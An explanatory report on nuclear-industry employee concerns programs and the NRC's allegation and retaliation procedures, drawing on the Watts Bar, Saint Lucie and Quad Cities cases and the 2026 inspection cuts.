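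The review doesn't work well for people who reported anonymously, because reviewers can't connect a dismissal to a concern if they don't know who raised it, and program staff who tell them may be breaking a promise. Some companies may also neglect the review. The NRC ordered TVA to check, at all its plants, whether proposed punishments were retaliatory and how they would affect the work environment. The NRC (2017) reported that one of those plants, Watts Bar, had not carried out parts of this process from November 2014 to August 2016. A voluntary review is presumably easier to neglect than one required by an order.

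### Who the program answers to

The main weakness of these programs is that the company pays the people who investigate it. Companies try to reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the program separate from the managers who run the plant. In 2016, TVA had one program employee at each plant. These employees belonged to a group called Nuclear Oversight, which also audited the quality of the plants' work. A vice president headed the group, so the staff did not report to the plant managers whose decisions they might investigate.

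This separation is harder in a small company. Paragon, a nuclear supplier, has a concerns committee that includes its chief executive, chief operating officer and head of human resources. Workers can take a concern directly to the top of the company, which may get a technical problem fixed quickly. But the arrangement is poorly suited to complaints about a committee member, such as the chief operating officer.

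Published descriptions of these programs seldom mention a direct line to a board of directors, and the NRC recommends only that program staff report to senior management. TVA had an indirect check on its program through its Nuclear Safety Review Board, whose charter covered the effectiveness of internal audits at TVA's plants. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017) found that quality assurance had not audited the program at Watts Bar for three years, although audits were due every two years. The review board failed to notice. TVA's directors learned of this from the inspector general, an office that investor-owned utilities don't have.

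TVA's program staff had a separate reporting line, but most still did not feel free to raise problems without fear of retaliation. The TVA Office of the Inspector General interviewed all four program employees below the manager for *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* (2016), and three reported this fear. Two said that management had ignored concerns they had raised, and one had felt pressure to change a report. All four said that they would still report a nuclear safety problem. The sample is tiny, and the answers depended on the wording, since three of the four also said they felt "safe" to raise concerns. The result still matters because these employees were responsible for reassuring everyone else.

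Program staff can also put pressure on others. NTD, a consulting firm that the inspector general hired, examined how TVA had responded to evidence that operators at Watts Bar were afraid to speak up. TVA had commissioned an independent investigation, but according to the consultants, program staff told the investigators what they could and could not put in their report, and wrote its executive summary. The summary referred to a "degraded work environment", a phrase with no regulatory meaning, instead of the NRC's term, "chilled work environment". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* attributes the wording to TVA's lawyers, who had told the program not to use the NRC's term. TVA's managers questioned the consultants' methods and called some of the information dated, though they generally agreed with the recommendations.

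The industry usually describes the program as only a backup. The industry guideline *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* gives line managers primary responsibility for safety culture and treats data from the concerns program as one of several sources of early warning. Some commenters on the NRC's 1996 policy statement questioned whether concerns programs helped build a strong safety culture at all. These views have some merit, because supervisors who send every awkward complaint to a separate office may never learn to handle one, and an office with one employee per plant can't fix everything.

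Companies also have an interest in handling concerns well. The GAO observed in 1997 that a utility's response to its employees' concerns affects its reputation with regulators, and therefore how much they trust it when they receive an allegation. This incentive probably discourages companies from ignoring problems such as a faulty valve. It is less reassuring when a finding would damage the company's reputation, as at Watts Bar, because the company then has a reason to soften it.

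A dispute at TVA in 2019 shows how much control a company keeps over its program. TVA decided to replace the program's staff with people from its skilled workforce. A spokesperson says in WDEF's *TVA makes changes to employee concerns program* that other companies had found people closer to the daily work more effective. This is plausible, since workers may prefer to confide in someone who understands the work. Gregory Boerschig, who headed Nuclear Oversight in 2016, called the program "truly a secondary path" in the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Changes to TVA's whistleblower program draw fire from critics*. TVA told employees that the program would still report independently of management. Garde, a lawyer, replied that 90% of the employees who answered surveys had been confident in the old program.

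The program had five staff members at the time, one of them at the corporate office. The News Courier's *NRC questioned over nuke oversight* (2019) reports that four hired lawyers and the fifth was forced to retire. Three former managers then filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, alleging that TVA had moved them to much lower-value jobs, according to The News Courier's *OSHA FILING* (2019). They also gave statements to the NRC in June 2020 in connection with a petition about the restructuring. Whether or not their complaint had merit, TVA was able to remove the people who investigated concerns about the company.

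The NRC interviewed workers across TVA in late spring 2019 and told Markey that the restructuring had no discernible effect on their willingness to raise safety concerns or use the program, though it was early to judge a new arrangement. In June, inspectors interviewed 12 members of Nuclear Oversight, more than half the group, and found them willing to raise concerns through at least one channel. The channels included the NRC itself, so someone who trusted nobody at TVA could have met this standard.

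### Reading a program's numbers

The NRC suggests several measures of whether workers trust a company's own channels. A company can compare the concerns and retaliation complaints it receives with those that go to the NRC as allegations, and it can track the share of concerns that arrive anonymously. The number and age of open cases may show whether the company resolves the concerns it receives. Each measure can mislead on its own, as in this example, which uses invented figures for two plants with 1,000 workers each.

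| Invented figures for one year | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns brought to the program | 40 | 40 |
| Anonymous concerns | 4 (10%) | 24 (60%) |
| Workers' allegations to the NRC | 4 | 20 |
| Cases open for more than 45 days at year's end | 2 | 15 |

Both programs received 40 concerns. At Plant A, most people gave their names, few went to the NRC, and the staff kept up with the work, which suggests that workers trust the program. At Plant B, most people withheld their names, and the NRC received one allegation for every two concerns the program received. Many workers there are probably afraid or think the program is useless. But the results could also have another explanation: Plant B might have introduced an anonymous hotline that year, had a single angry worker who sent the NRC 12 allegations, and lost its only investigator to illness.

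Now suppose that both programs receive only 20 concerns the next year. If allegations to the NRC rise from 20 to 35 at Plant B, workers are probably giving up on the program. If allegations stay at four at Plant A, supervisors may be solving more problems themselves, or workers may have stopped telling anyone. The counts don't show which, because they all depend on people speaking up. The NRC also suggests tracking how many serious problems come to light through a failure or an outside inspection, which helps because a valve that fails in service is counted even if everyone who knew about it kept quiet.

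Another objection to the 2004 draft was that people go to the NRC for many reasons, some of them selfish. NRC staff answered that the total number of allegations from a whole workforce could still reflect its general condition. Some evidence supports their view. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture* describes a 2010 survey covering 97% of operating US nuclear plants, in which plants whose employees saw less of a questioning attitude tended to have more allegations. This correlation doesn't establish that the weaker questioning attitude drove people to the NRC.

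Changes in the number of allegations have to be interpreted in context, as two plants show. At Palisades in Michigan, allegations fell from 11 in 2013 to two in 2016. A workforce survey had also found an improvement, which makes it less likely that workers had just stopped raising concerns. At Watts Bar, workers made 18 allegations in the first eight months of 2016 and 16 in the last four, after TVA had begun to repair the work environment. The inspector general took the increase as a bad sign. It may have been, but the NRC's intervention could also have made workers more confident about going to the agency.

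Counts also depend on workforce size. Allegations at TVA fell between 1996 and 2003, and the inspector general noted that much of the drop had been attributed to job cuts.

### Evidence on use and effectiveness

The best public figures on use date from 2006, when TVA's inspector general surveyed 181 TVA nuclear employees and 154 contractor employees. About 89% of the TVA employees said they would take a nuclear safety problem to the concerns program, but only 10.5% had ever used it. That share had ranged from 9% to 17% in surveys since 1996. By contrast, 66% had written an ordinary problem report in the previous two years.

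The case files also show low use. TVA's program and those of its contractors closed 248 files in 23 months, when about 7,300 people had access to the plants. That is roughly 18 cases a year for every 1,000 workers. Low use is not a failure in itself, since workers should need the program less at a plant where supervisors listen. But it means that a few badly handled cases can make up much of what workers know about the program.

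Few independent evaluations of these programs are public, and the most detailed ones are of the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) program. The industry has written guidelines for evaluating concerns programs, and NTD suggested that TVA use them in future audits. Even a good audit of case files misses everyone who didn't come forward. Workers at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida were reluctant to use their program, and Millstone's owner had to rebuild its program.

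The NRC based its 2005 advice on inspections of troubled programs, reviews of successful ones and conversations with people in the industry. It did not test whether the recommended practices worked. NRC staff removed the phrase "best practices" from the title after someone raised a concern during drafting that it would suggest the practices had been objectively shown to be effective.

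## How the NRC handles an allegation

A worker who distrusts the company's own channels can take a concern to the NRC. NRC staff then follow Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations* (2024), an internal manual that binds NRC employees but not licensees. The NRC's *Licensee Oversight Programs* catalog lists the January 2024 version as active.

### From first contact to the review board

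The NRC accepts allegations without proof, and NRC employees who recognize one in a newspaper or on social media should treat it like any other. Staff do not accept information off the record. If a caller refuses to give a name, the employee should note the number on the caller ID, tell the caller they have it, and ask whether the NRC may use the number if it needs more information. This could unsettle a nervous caller, and the directive asks staff to report any sign that the practice is harming the allegation program.

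The NRC does not handle every complaint as an allegation. A problem already in the plant's corrective action program is not an allegation unless the worker can explain why the plant is mishandling it. Complaints about NRC employees go to the agency's inspector general. The NRC does not process a retaliation claim unless it comes from the person who suffered the retaliation. It does process a complaint that a plant's workers are afraid to speak up, even though no regulation allows it to cite the plant for that.

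Suppose the maintenance worker phones a resident inspector about the falsified valve test. The directive sets these time limits, most of which describe normal practice and allow exceptions.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 5 days | The inspector sends the allegation to an allegation coordinator. |
| Within 30 days | A review board meets, and the NRC sends the worker a letter restating the concerns. |
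| Every 180 days | The worker receives an update if the case is still open. |
| At 6 months, then about every 4 months | The board reconsiders the case, unless only certain matters remain, such as a retaliation investigation. |
| At the end | The worker receives a closing letter. |
| Within 30 days of an objection to that letter | The NRC replies. |

The Allegation Review Board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the NRC office responsible for the case. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if the allegation involves retaliation or deliberate wrongdoing. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety and decides who will look into it.

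Until the board meets, staff generally do not check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the licensee. An ordinary concern can therefore wait a month before anyone examines it. NRC managers can act at once and hold the board meeting afterward if the allegation raises an "overriding safety issue", which the directive defines as an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. Whether the valve qualifies would depend on what it does in an accident.

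The valve worker has raised at least two concerns: the valve may not close in time, and a colleague may have lied about testing it. The board can assign these concerns to different people.

### Who checks the concern

NRC inspectors can examine the valve and its records. The NRC would refer the possible lie to its Office of Investigations, whose criminal investigators handle suspected wrongdoing. The NRC defines wrongdoing as a violation that is deliberate or results from careless disregard of the rules.

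The NRC can also send the licensee a request for information, asking it to investigate the concern and report back. Under the directive, staff should do this "whenever possible and appropriate", and in every case that involves an overriding safety issue. One reason is that the licensee has the equipment, documents and people at hand. The NRC also learns something about how the company treats employees' concerns.

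One objection to asking the company is that the worker may have gone to the NRC precisely because they distrusted it. Allegers made this complaint during the NRC's 1993–94 review, and the watchdog group POGO repeated it after a panel discussion with the agency in February 2009. The policy then was to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response", and POGO wanted the NRC to refer as few as possible. The current wording is milder, and staff must reach their own conclusion after the company replies, but the directive still favors asking the company.

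It does restrict when staff can ask. Except where there is an overriding safety issue, they generally should not send a request in any of these situations:

- The letter would need so much detail that it could identify the worker, unless the worker accepts that risk.
- The company could use the letter to undermine an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the letter.
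- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the NRC to share it.

The board should also consider the worker's opinion of the idea and how well the company has answered earlier requests. Staff should make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker before sending the letter. In the letter, the NRC states how qualified and independent it expects the investigators to be. If the investigators interview employees or inspect a sample of equipment, the NRC expects the company to justify the number of interviews, the questions and the sample size.

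NRC staff then review the company's answer and should independently verify parts of it. If the company's work was not thorough, the staff can ask it to try again or can investigate the concern themselves.

Under these safeguards, the NRC probably wouldn't refer the valve case to the company at first, because a letter about the falsified test could warn the colleague or expose the worker. An inspector could instead review the valve's records during a routine inspection.

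The safeguards are weaker when the company has investigated badly but written a good report. Staff can meet the directive's verification standard by confirming that the procedures cited in the company's answer exist and apply, or by reviewing recent inspection results. Neither check would reveal that the company's investigator had avoided hard questions. The restriction on accusations against senior managers also doesn't cover accusations against a supervisor whom senior managers want to protect.

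POGO's objection is therefore strongest when the concern is about people rather than equipment. If a worker reports a leaking pump, the company can probably check it in an afternoon, and an NRC inspector would need its help anyway. Researchers could test the objection by checking whether the NRC confirms a smaller share of concerns when it relies on the company's answer, but the agency's annual statistics do not separate those cases from the rest.

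### How far the NRC can protect a name

NRC staff file allegations by number and share a worker's name only with colleagues who need it. Board members generally don't use names in their meetings, according to the NRC's backgrounder. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* describes sources as confidential even within the NRC, with very few exceptions. Inspectors should write up a problem without mentioning that anyone reported it. If a licensee asks whether a particular person went to the NRC, the agency's practice is to neither confirm nor deny it.

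The NRC does not promise anonymity, and staff are supposed to explain the limits at the outset. The agency may have to disclose a name for any of the following reasons:

- There is an overriding safety issue.
- A court or an NRC judge orders it, or Congress or another government agency needs the information.
- The NRC needs the name for a wrongdoing investigation or an enforcement hearing.
- The Freedom of Information Act requires it.
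- The worker has acted in a way that defeats the purpose of secrecy, such as holding a press conference.

A senior official must usually approve the disclosure of a worker's name, and staff must tell the worker about it. The Office of Investigations can disclose a name at its discretion to pursue a wrongdoing case, although someone should make a reasonable effort to explain the decision to the worker.

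If the NRC investigates a retaliation complaint, the worker always loses their anonymity, because investigators can't ask a company why it dismissed someone without naming the person.

The NRC can offer a signed confidentiality agreement to someone who would otherwise refuse to talk. Staff dealing with that person may use plain envelopes and rental cars instead of government ones. Only the agency's most senior officials can revoke the agreement, and should do so only in extreme cases. A court can still order the NRC to reveal the person's name. The agreement is not available for retaliation complaints. The NRC may subpoena someone who turns down the agreement and still withholds important information, if it knows how to reach them.

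### The closing letter

The NRC can't close a case until it has reached a conclusion on each concern or decided that it has too little information to reach one. The closing letter restates the concerns and describes what the NRC did about them and what it concluded. If the licensee investigated, the letter should also describe the licensee's answer and how the NRC checked it.

The NRC can confirm the facts a worker reported and still find no violation. Suppose nobody tested the valve that day, but the plant had properly rescheduled the test and the worker had misread the record. The letter would acknowledge that no test took place and explain why this was neither a violation nor a safety problem.

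Workers who report security problems learn much less. If the problem could be a weakness shared by many facilities, the letter repeats the concern but gives no details of the NRC's evaluation or conclusion. This protects information that an attacker could use, but a guard who reports such a weakness may never find out whether the agency agreed and can't tell whether it reviewed the concern carefully.

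A worker who disagrees with the NRC's conclusion can write back. The review board must then meet again to discuss the objection with senior management and decide whether to do more. This is a real second review, but the same office conducts it, so it is not an independent appeal.

### The separate track for retaliation

A worker who fears future retaliation can ask the NRC to intervene. If the fear is reasonable and the worker agrees to be named, the agency can tell the company's senior managers that it knows about the situation and will monitor it.

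If the plant has already dismissed the worker, the review board first decides, with a lawyer's help, whether there is a prima facie case. There is one if the worker's account, taken at face value, supports a reasonable inference that all four legal elements of retaliation are present. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, 41% of retaliation concerns at reactors met this test in 2024, up from 39% in 2023, so most complaints failed before anyone investigated the employer's motives.

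When a complaint passes, the NRC normally offers mediation before it opens an investigation. A neutral mediator helps the worker and the employer look for a settlement, and either side can leave at any time. If they settle, the NRC will not investigate or penalize the company, as long as the agency's lawyers find no clause that illegally restricts the worker from raising concerns. A settlement through the company's own mediation program has the same effect. The case can go to the Office of Investigations if the worker declines mediation, the company ignores the offer, or the talks fail. If the worker doesn't respond to the offer, the board considers closing the case.

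Mediation can give a worker money or their job back, neither of which the NRC can order. The agency also believes a settlement repairs the work environment faster than an investigation. But a company with a weak defense can pay to avoid an official finding, and the worker's colleagues may never learn whether the manager broke the law.

The NRC made 18 offers of mediation in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025, one case mediated in 2024 had settled, and it came from an allegation made before that year. Two were still open, so the other five had apparently ended without a settlement. That is well below the historical settlement rate of about 50%, though eight cases are too few to establish a trend.

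An investigation begins with a 90-day evaluation and can take up to a year. If the investigators conclude that retaliation occurred, they inform the Department of Justice, which can consider a criminal case. The NRC generally suspends its own work if the department takes the case. Otherwise, the NRC may hold a conference with the company or enter a second kind of mediation with it before deciding on a penalty.

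The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives the number of retaliation investigations in each of the last five fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 16 |
| 2022 | 10 | 12 |
| 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| 2024 | 19 | 18 |
| 2025 | 23 | 25 |

Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises licensees, reports in *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* that the number of investigations opened each year has more than doubled since 2021 but is still well below the average of 40 a year in the four years before the pandemic. Like a rise in allegations, the increase is ambiguous, and investigations may just be recovering from an unusually quiet period.

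The office closed 62 investigations of all kinds in fiscal 2025, all within 12 months. Morgan Lewis notes that the office did not report how many of them substantiated the allegation, though it had done so in earlier years.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority penalty

Even when investigators find retaliation, the NRC may not be able to sustain the finding. In one case, investigators concluded that two former TVA employees had suffered adverse actions after raising concerns about a chilled work environment. In August 2020, the NRC (2020) announced a $606,942 penalty against TVA. It also barred a senior TVA executive from NRC-licensed work for five years and issued a notice of violation to another manager.

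The case involved four alleged violations of section 50.7, which bans retaliation. The investigations ended in October 2019 and January 2020, according to the cover letter to the NRC's *Order Imposing Civil Penalty* (2020). The agency imposed the penalty by order in late October 2020. A month later, the Tennessee Valley Authority (2020) denied all the violations and asked for a hearing.

The agency's position then weakened. In February 2021, its staff lowered the severity levels of the violations, as the title of *Reduction of Severity Levels in the October 29, 2020, Order* (2021) indicates. On November 3, a panel of three administrative judges decided part of the case without a full hearing. On November 8, the staff withdrew the notice of violation and the entire penalty against TVA. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) closed the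 proceeding on November 10.

TVA therefore paid nothing under the order, and no violation by the company remained in force. The timing suggests that the judges' ruling had badly damaged the staff's case. The withdrawal does not establish that the two employees were treated fairly, because no judge ruled on the whole dispute after a full hearing. An NRC investigator's conclusion is only the first stage of enforcement, and the agency took more than two years from the end of the first investigation to decide not to defend this one.

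Large penalties are unusual. In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, its category for more serious violations, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Only 12 carried a proposed fine. The fines totaled $203,400, about a third of the TVA penalty, and none was against a reactor licensee. These figures cover violations of every kind, not just retaliation. The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because licensees often avoid a fine by finding and correcting the violation themselves. But a worker deciding whether to speak up has little reason to expect that the NRC will fine the plant.

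### How many allegations the NRC confirms

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, covering reactors, other users of nuclear materials and their suppliers. These totals leave out many concerns about hospitals and industrial users, because 39 states regulate most of these licensees under agreements with the NRC. The 13 state programs that the NRC reviewed in 2024 had received 182 allegations in a year.

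An allegation typically contains one to three concerns, and the NRC judges each one separately. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of nuclear materials concerns. The annual figure for reactors ranged from 18% in 2024 to 26% in 2023. The gap between reactors and materials may partly reflect the kinds of concerns people report. In recent years, many materials concerns have involved radioactive products for sale online, and an inspector can check some of these by looking at the listing.

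The plant-by-plant counts in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* total 737 allegations about operating reactors from outside the agency between January 2022 and June 2026. *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows 81 still open, and *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* shows 129 that were substantiated and led to regulatory action, such as a violation or an order. Those 129 are about one in five of the closed cases, or 29 a year.

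With a rate this low, an allegation is a poor basis for assuming a company has done something wrong. That doesn't mean the other 80% were false or that the workers were dishonest. The NRC invites reports from people who have no proof, and it leaves a concern unsubstantiated if the evidence is too thin or if the facts are true but break no rule. A program with a low rate can still be very useful, for example if four out of five reports lead nowhere but the fifth uncovers a valve that would have failed in an accident.

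The rate also combines concerns from different sources. Companies reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, often after starting an internal investigation. If the NRC confirms these more often than average, it confirms workers' reports less often than the overall rate suggests. The published numbers don't show whether this is the case.

By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised at reactors in 2024. This is weak evidence against either the complaints or the agency, because only 26% of the cases that met the prima facie test had closed. In 83% of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn the complaint after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation.

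The report gives these as percentages, but the smallest whole numbers that fit them are as follows.

| Reactor retaliation concerns raised in 2024 | Smallest number that fits |
|---|---|
| Received | 56 |
| Met the prima facie test | 23 |
| Closed by April 30, 2025 | 6 |
| Closed because the worker withdrew | 5 |
| Closed for another reason | 1 |

If these numbers are right, the rate of zero is based on a single case that closed for a reason other than withdrawal. The numbers are at least plausible, since the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 88 complaints that met the test at operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026, or about 20 a year.

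The withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some workers may have found another job, settled privately or decided their case was weak. Others may have been unwilling to spend a year in a dispute with their employer. The agency could ask people why they withdrew and publish the answers. It could also have outsiders re-examine a random sample of closed cases, as TVA's inspector general did with the files of the company's concerns program.

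## How the NRC finds and corrects a workplace where people fear to speak

An allegation usually concerns one problem, but several from the same plant may mean that its workers have stopped trusting their managers. The NRC calls a work environment "chilled" when several people or groups believe that managers discourage or suppress safety concerns. No regulation forbids a chilled environment, so the agency can't rely on violations to find one. It mainly looks for one by counting allegations and interviewing workers.

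### Which plants get a closer look

Each year, NRC staff count the allegations that current and former employees and contractors made about each reactor site. They add anonymous allegations, which they assume also came from insiders. They compare each site's total with the median for all operating sites, which was three in 2024, according to the NRC. Larger workforces tend to produce more allegations, so the threshold for a closer review rises with the size of the site.

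| Type of site | Staff review it if its count is above | Threshold for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 times the median | 6.75 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 times the median | 9 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 times the median | 13.5 |

Two sites exceeded the threshold for review: Saint Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities in Illinois, with 11. Both have two reactors, so their threshold was nine. Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee, had eight allegations and was not reviewed. Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina, had six and was not reviewed either.

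The rows of the table overlap, because a site can have two reactors and a small workforce. About 425 people work at Saint Lucie on an average day, according to The Tributary, a Florida news organization that investigated the plant with the Tampa Bay Times. By headcount, the plant belongs in the first row. The choice of row made no difference in 2024, because the plant's 20 allegations exceeded all three thresholds, but it could matter for a site with seven or eight allegations.

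The rule is also sensitive to small changes in the median. If the median had been two, the thresholds would have fallen by a third, and both Sequoyah and Harris would have crossed them. If workers at many plants became frightened at once and complained more, the median would rise, and the rule might not flag any more plants than before. The rule can't flag a plant where everyone is too afraid to contact the NRC, so somebody has to go and ask the workers there.

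### What inspectors ask

Until 2026, the NRC assessed whether each plant had a safety-conscious work environment as part of its problem identification and resolution inspection. A team, usually of four, visited every two years to check whether the plant was finding and fixing its own problems. The team also assessed how the plant learned from events elsewhere and how well it audited itself.

The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the current version of the procedure, still advises inspectors to interview mostly non-supervisors from a range of departments, including contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. Besides asking whether workers feel free to speak, inspectors can ask whether they trust the employee concerns program to keep what they say confidential, and how managers react when a safety concern threatens the schedule. The question about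 the schedule may reveal more than a direct one. The maintenance worker with the suspect valve test might deny being afraid, but describe a manager who shouts whenever a retest delays a restart.

Inspectors should also look for causes other than retaliation. An overworked crew may stop reporting problems because each report creates more work, and people who have seen no action on earlier reports may not bother to write another.

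If the interviews or allegations suggest a chilled environment, the NRC can send inspectors back under a separate procedure, IP 93100, *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2011). The inspectors review the last 18 months of allegations, employee concerns and corrective action records. They interview the people involved in the original concern, their managers, the head of the employee concerns program, and randomly chosen workers from the same group and from others. They may also watch supervisors with their staff, for instance at a briefing before a job.

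If the fear seems to extend beyond one or two people, the inspectors can hold focus groups of eight to 12 randomly chosen workers, with supervisors in separate groups. The procedure treats 10–20% of each work group as a sufficient sample. The NRC estimated that the whole exercise would take 60 to 80 hours, and the head of the agency's regional office must approve it.

### Chilling effect letters and Watts Bar

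When the NRC concludes that a work environment is chilled and needs correcting, it typically sends the company a chilling effect letter. The letter imposes no fine. It is meant to make sure the company is taking suitable steps to get people to speak up again.

The NRC sent TVA's Watts Bar plant a letter in March 2016 after finding that employees feared harassment, intimidation and retaliation if they raised safety concerns (Associated Press, 2017). TVA commissioned an investigation in response, but consultants to its inspector general said TVA suppressed some of the negative findings. For five months after the letter, the plant also continued to neglect parts of the NRC-ordered reviews of proposed punishments.

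The NRC's later allegation counts don't show a steady recovery. In 2023 Watts Bar had 11 allegations from onsite sources, the second-highest count of any operating site, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*. It had three in 2025. The 2023 allegations may have been unrelated to the events of 2016, but other evidence also suggests that recovery is slow. Gay Henson, an officer of a union that represents engineers, told The Tributary that it took years to undo the damage at a TVA nuclear site where workers who raised concerns had been fired.

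The main weakness of a chilling effect letter is that it leaves the company to diagnose the problem. The senior managers who choose the investigators and receive the results may be the ones who caused the fear. The NRC can instead order outside oversight, as it did at Millstone, but that is a much more drastic step.

The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024, although it confirmed that year that Saint Lucie had a chilled work environment.

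### Saint Lucie

Florida Power & Light's Saint Lucie nuclear plant had a history of retaliation. In March 2017, a contract worker there lost their job after raising a safety concern. The NRC concluded that a vice president had wrongly ended the job and created a fake journal to justify it, according to the Miami Herald's *Feds fine FPL after St. Lucie plant boss fired worker who raised*. The company faced a $232,000 fine.

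In 2024, onsite allegations rose from four to 20. They included ten concerns about a chilled environment, six about retaliation and five about the corrective action program. Most of the reports came from employees who had identified themselves to the NRC. The agency classified only 4% of the reports as anonymous, although The Tributary described them that way.

The NRC completed a problem identification and resolution inspection at the plant on June 28. For the routine check of the work environment, the team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. It found that people in these departments felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but most of the 12 were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program.

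A specialist in assessing safety culture led a separate review of the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. After interviews with about 75 people, the NRC concluded that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment. Most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command.

According to The Tributary's account of the inspection report, most operations staff were reluctant to take concerns to anyone above their direct supervisor. They knew of several incidents in which senior managers had reacted to safety concerns in ways that "could be perceived as retaliation", and they believed top officials cared only about production. Some would not even file an anonymous complaint online, in case the company recorded their computer's address, and passed their concerns to a union representative instead.

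The routine check would have been badly misleading on its own, partly because it covered only twelve people from four departments, an average of three each. Suppose one in five people in a department is afraid to speak. Inspectors who question three people from that department at random have a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of finding no one who is afraid, even if everyone answers honestly. This may have mattered in chemistry, one of the four departments, which accounted for a fifth of the year's concerns about a chilled environment.

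A larger sample from the same four departments would still have missed the main problem, because none of the 12 worked in operations. Fear often depends on which managers a group works for, so a plant's engineers may speak freely while its control room staff are afraid to. The NRC looked closely at operations only because of the rise in allegations, which it told the company had prompted the review. The 75 interviews then established that the fear was widespread.

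The company's own program would not have given as strong a warning. Its staff had noticed an increase in concerns from operations, but they had seen none about retaliation in 2024, while the NRC received six. The NRC closed all six as unsubstantiated, and a third of the people who had raised them chose not to pursue them. The NRC therefore confirmed that operators were afraid, but not that anyone had broken the law.

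Inspectors returned in December 2024 to review the company's corrective actions. They came back in March 2025, spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations, and examined two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture from the previous four months. They found no new safety culture issues. That is encouraging, but it does not show that most operators would now go to their managers with concerns, and the NRC did not give a new figure for how many would in its annual report.

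Saint Lucie had only two onsite allegations in 2025 and two more in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that the work environment has improved or that people have given up on the NRC, although the March interviews make the second explanation less likely.

None of this affected the plant's official rating. The NRC (2025) announced that Saint Lucie had "operated safely throughout 2024". A company spokesperson told The Tributary that the NRC rated its reactors green, the best rating, and had cited no violation over the work environment because the company was already correcting it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought "grade inflation" had made green ratings less meaningful. The rating does not measure the work environment, and a plant can run well for some time while its operators are afraid. Anyone who saw only the rating would not have known that most operators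 distrusted senior management.

### Quad Cities

Quad Cities also crossed the threshold in 2024, when its onsite allegations rose from three to 11. The NRC's inspection there late that year was much broader than the routine check at Saint Lucie.

| Review | People interviewed | Departments | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie, routine check | 12 | Engineering, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection | Healthy, but most hesitated to use the concerns program |
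| Saint Lucie, focused review | About 75 | Operations | Chilled |
| Quad Cities | 179 | Operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance, security | Adequate |

The Quad Cities sample included first-line supervisors, and inspectors separately interviewed department managers and the head of the employee concerns program. They also checked the plant's response to an earlier IP 93100 inspection, in August 2023, and concluded that the plant had addressed the findings.

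The allegations themselves were less alarming than those at Saint Lucie. Security was the most common subject, and the only allegation of a chilled environment was anonymous and too vague for the NRC to evaluate. The plant's concerns program received more nuclear safety concerns than in the year before, which suggests that workers were still willing to use it.

The result supports the NRC's practice of treating a high allegation count as a reason to investigate, not as proof of fear. It also means the allegation rule can produce false alarms, and resolving one properly takes many interviews. The 179 people at Quad Cities could still have hidden their fear from inspectors, but a review of five departments is much less likely to miss a problem confined to one of them.

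### What the 2026 cuts change

In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a 38% cut in the hours spent on baseline inspections, which every plant receives regardless of its record. The agency's staff had proposed the cut in response to the 2024 ADVANCE Act and President Trump's executive order on the NRC. For a typical two-reactor site, the annual total would fall from 2,018 hours to 1,245.

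The staff wanted to abolish the two-yearly team inspection and give its work to the resident inspectors. They argued that plants had become safer while inspection hours had barely changed. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that events with a heightened risk of a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that sudden reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. He also noted that none of the 12 most significant findings under the problem identification procedure in ten years had come from the team inspection.

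The commissioners kept the team but told the staff to send it every three years instead of two, cut two of its members, and limit it to the corrective action program, as Herrera recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026). NRC staff first budgeted 105 to 121 hours for each visit, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. By September the NRC had reduced this to 64 to 81 hours, or about a week on site.

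The team therefore no longer has to assess the work environment. Inspectors must examine at least seven selected issues at each site every year, and the procedure allows but does not require them to use one of these to evaluate whether people feel free to speak. Confirming that plants have a safety-conscious work environment is still a stated objective of the procedure, but inspectors could now complete every required sample at a plant for years without interviewing anyone about fear of retaliation.

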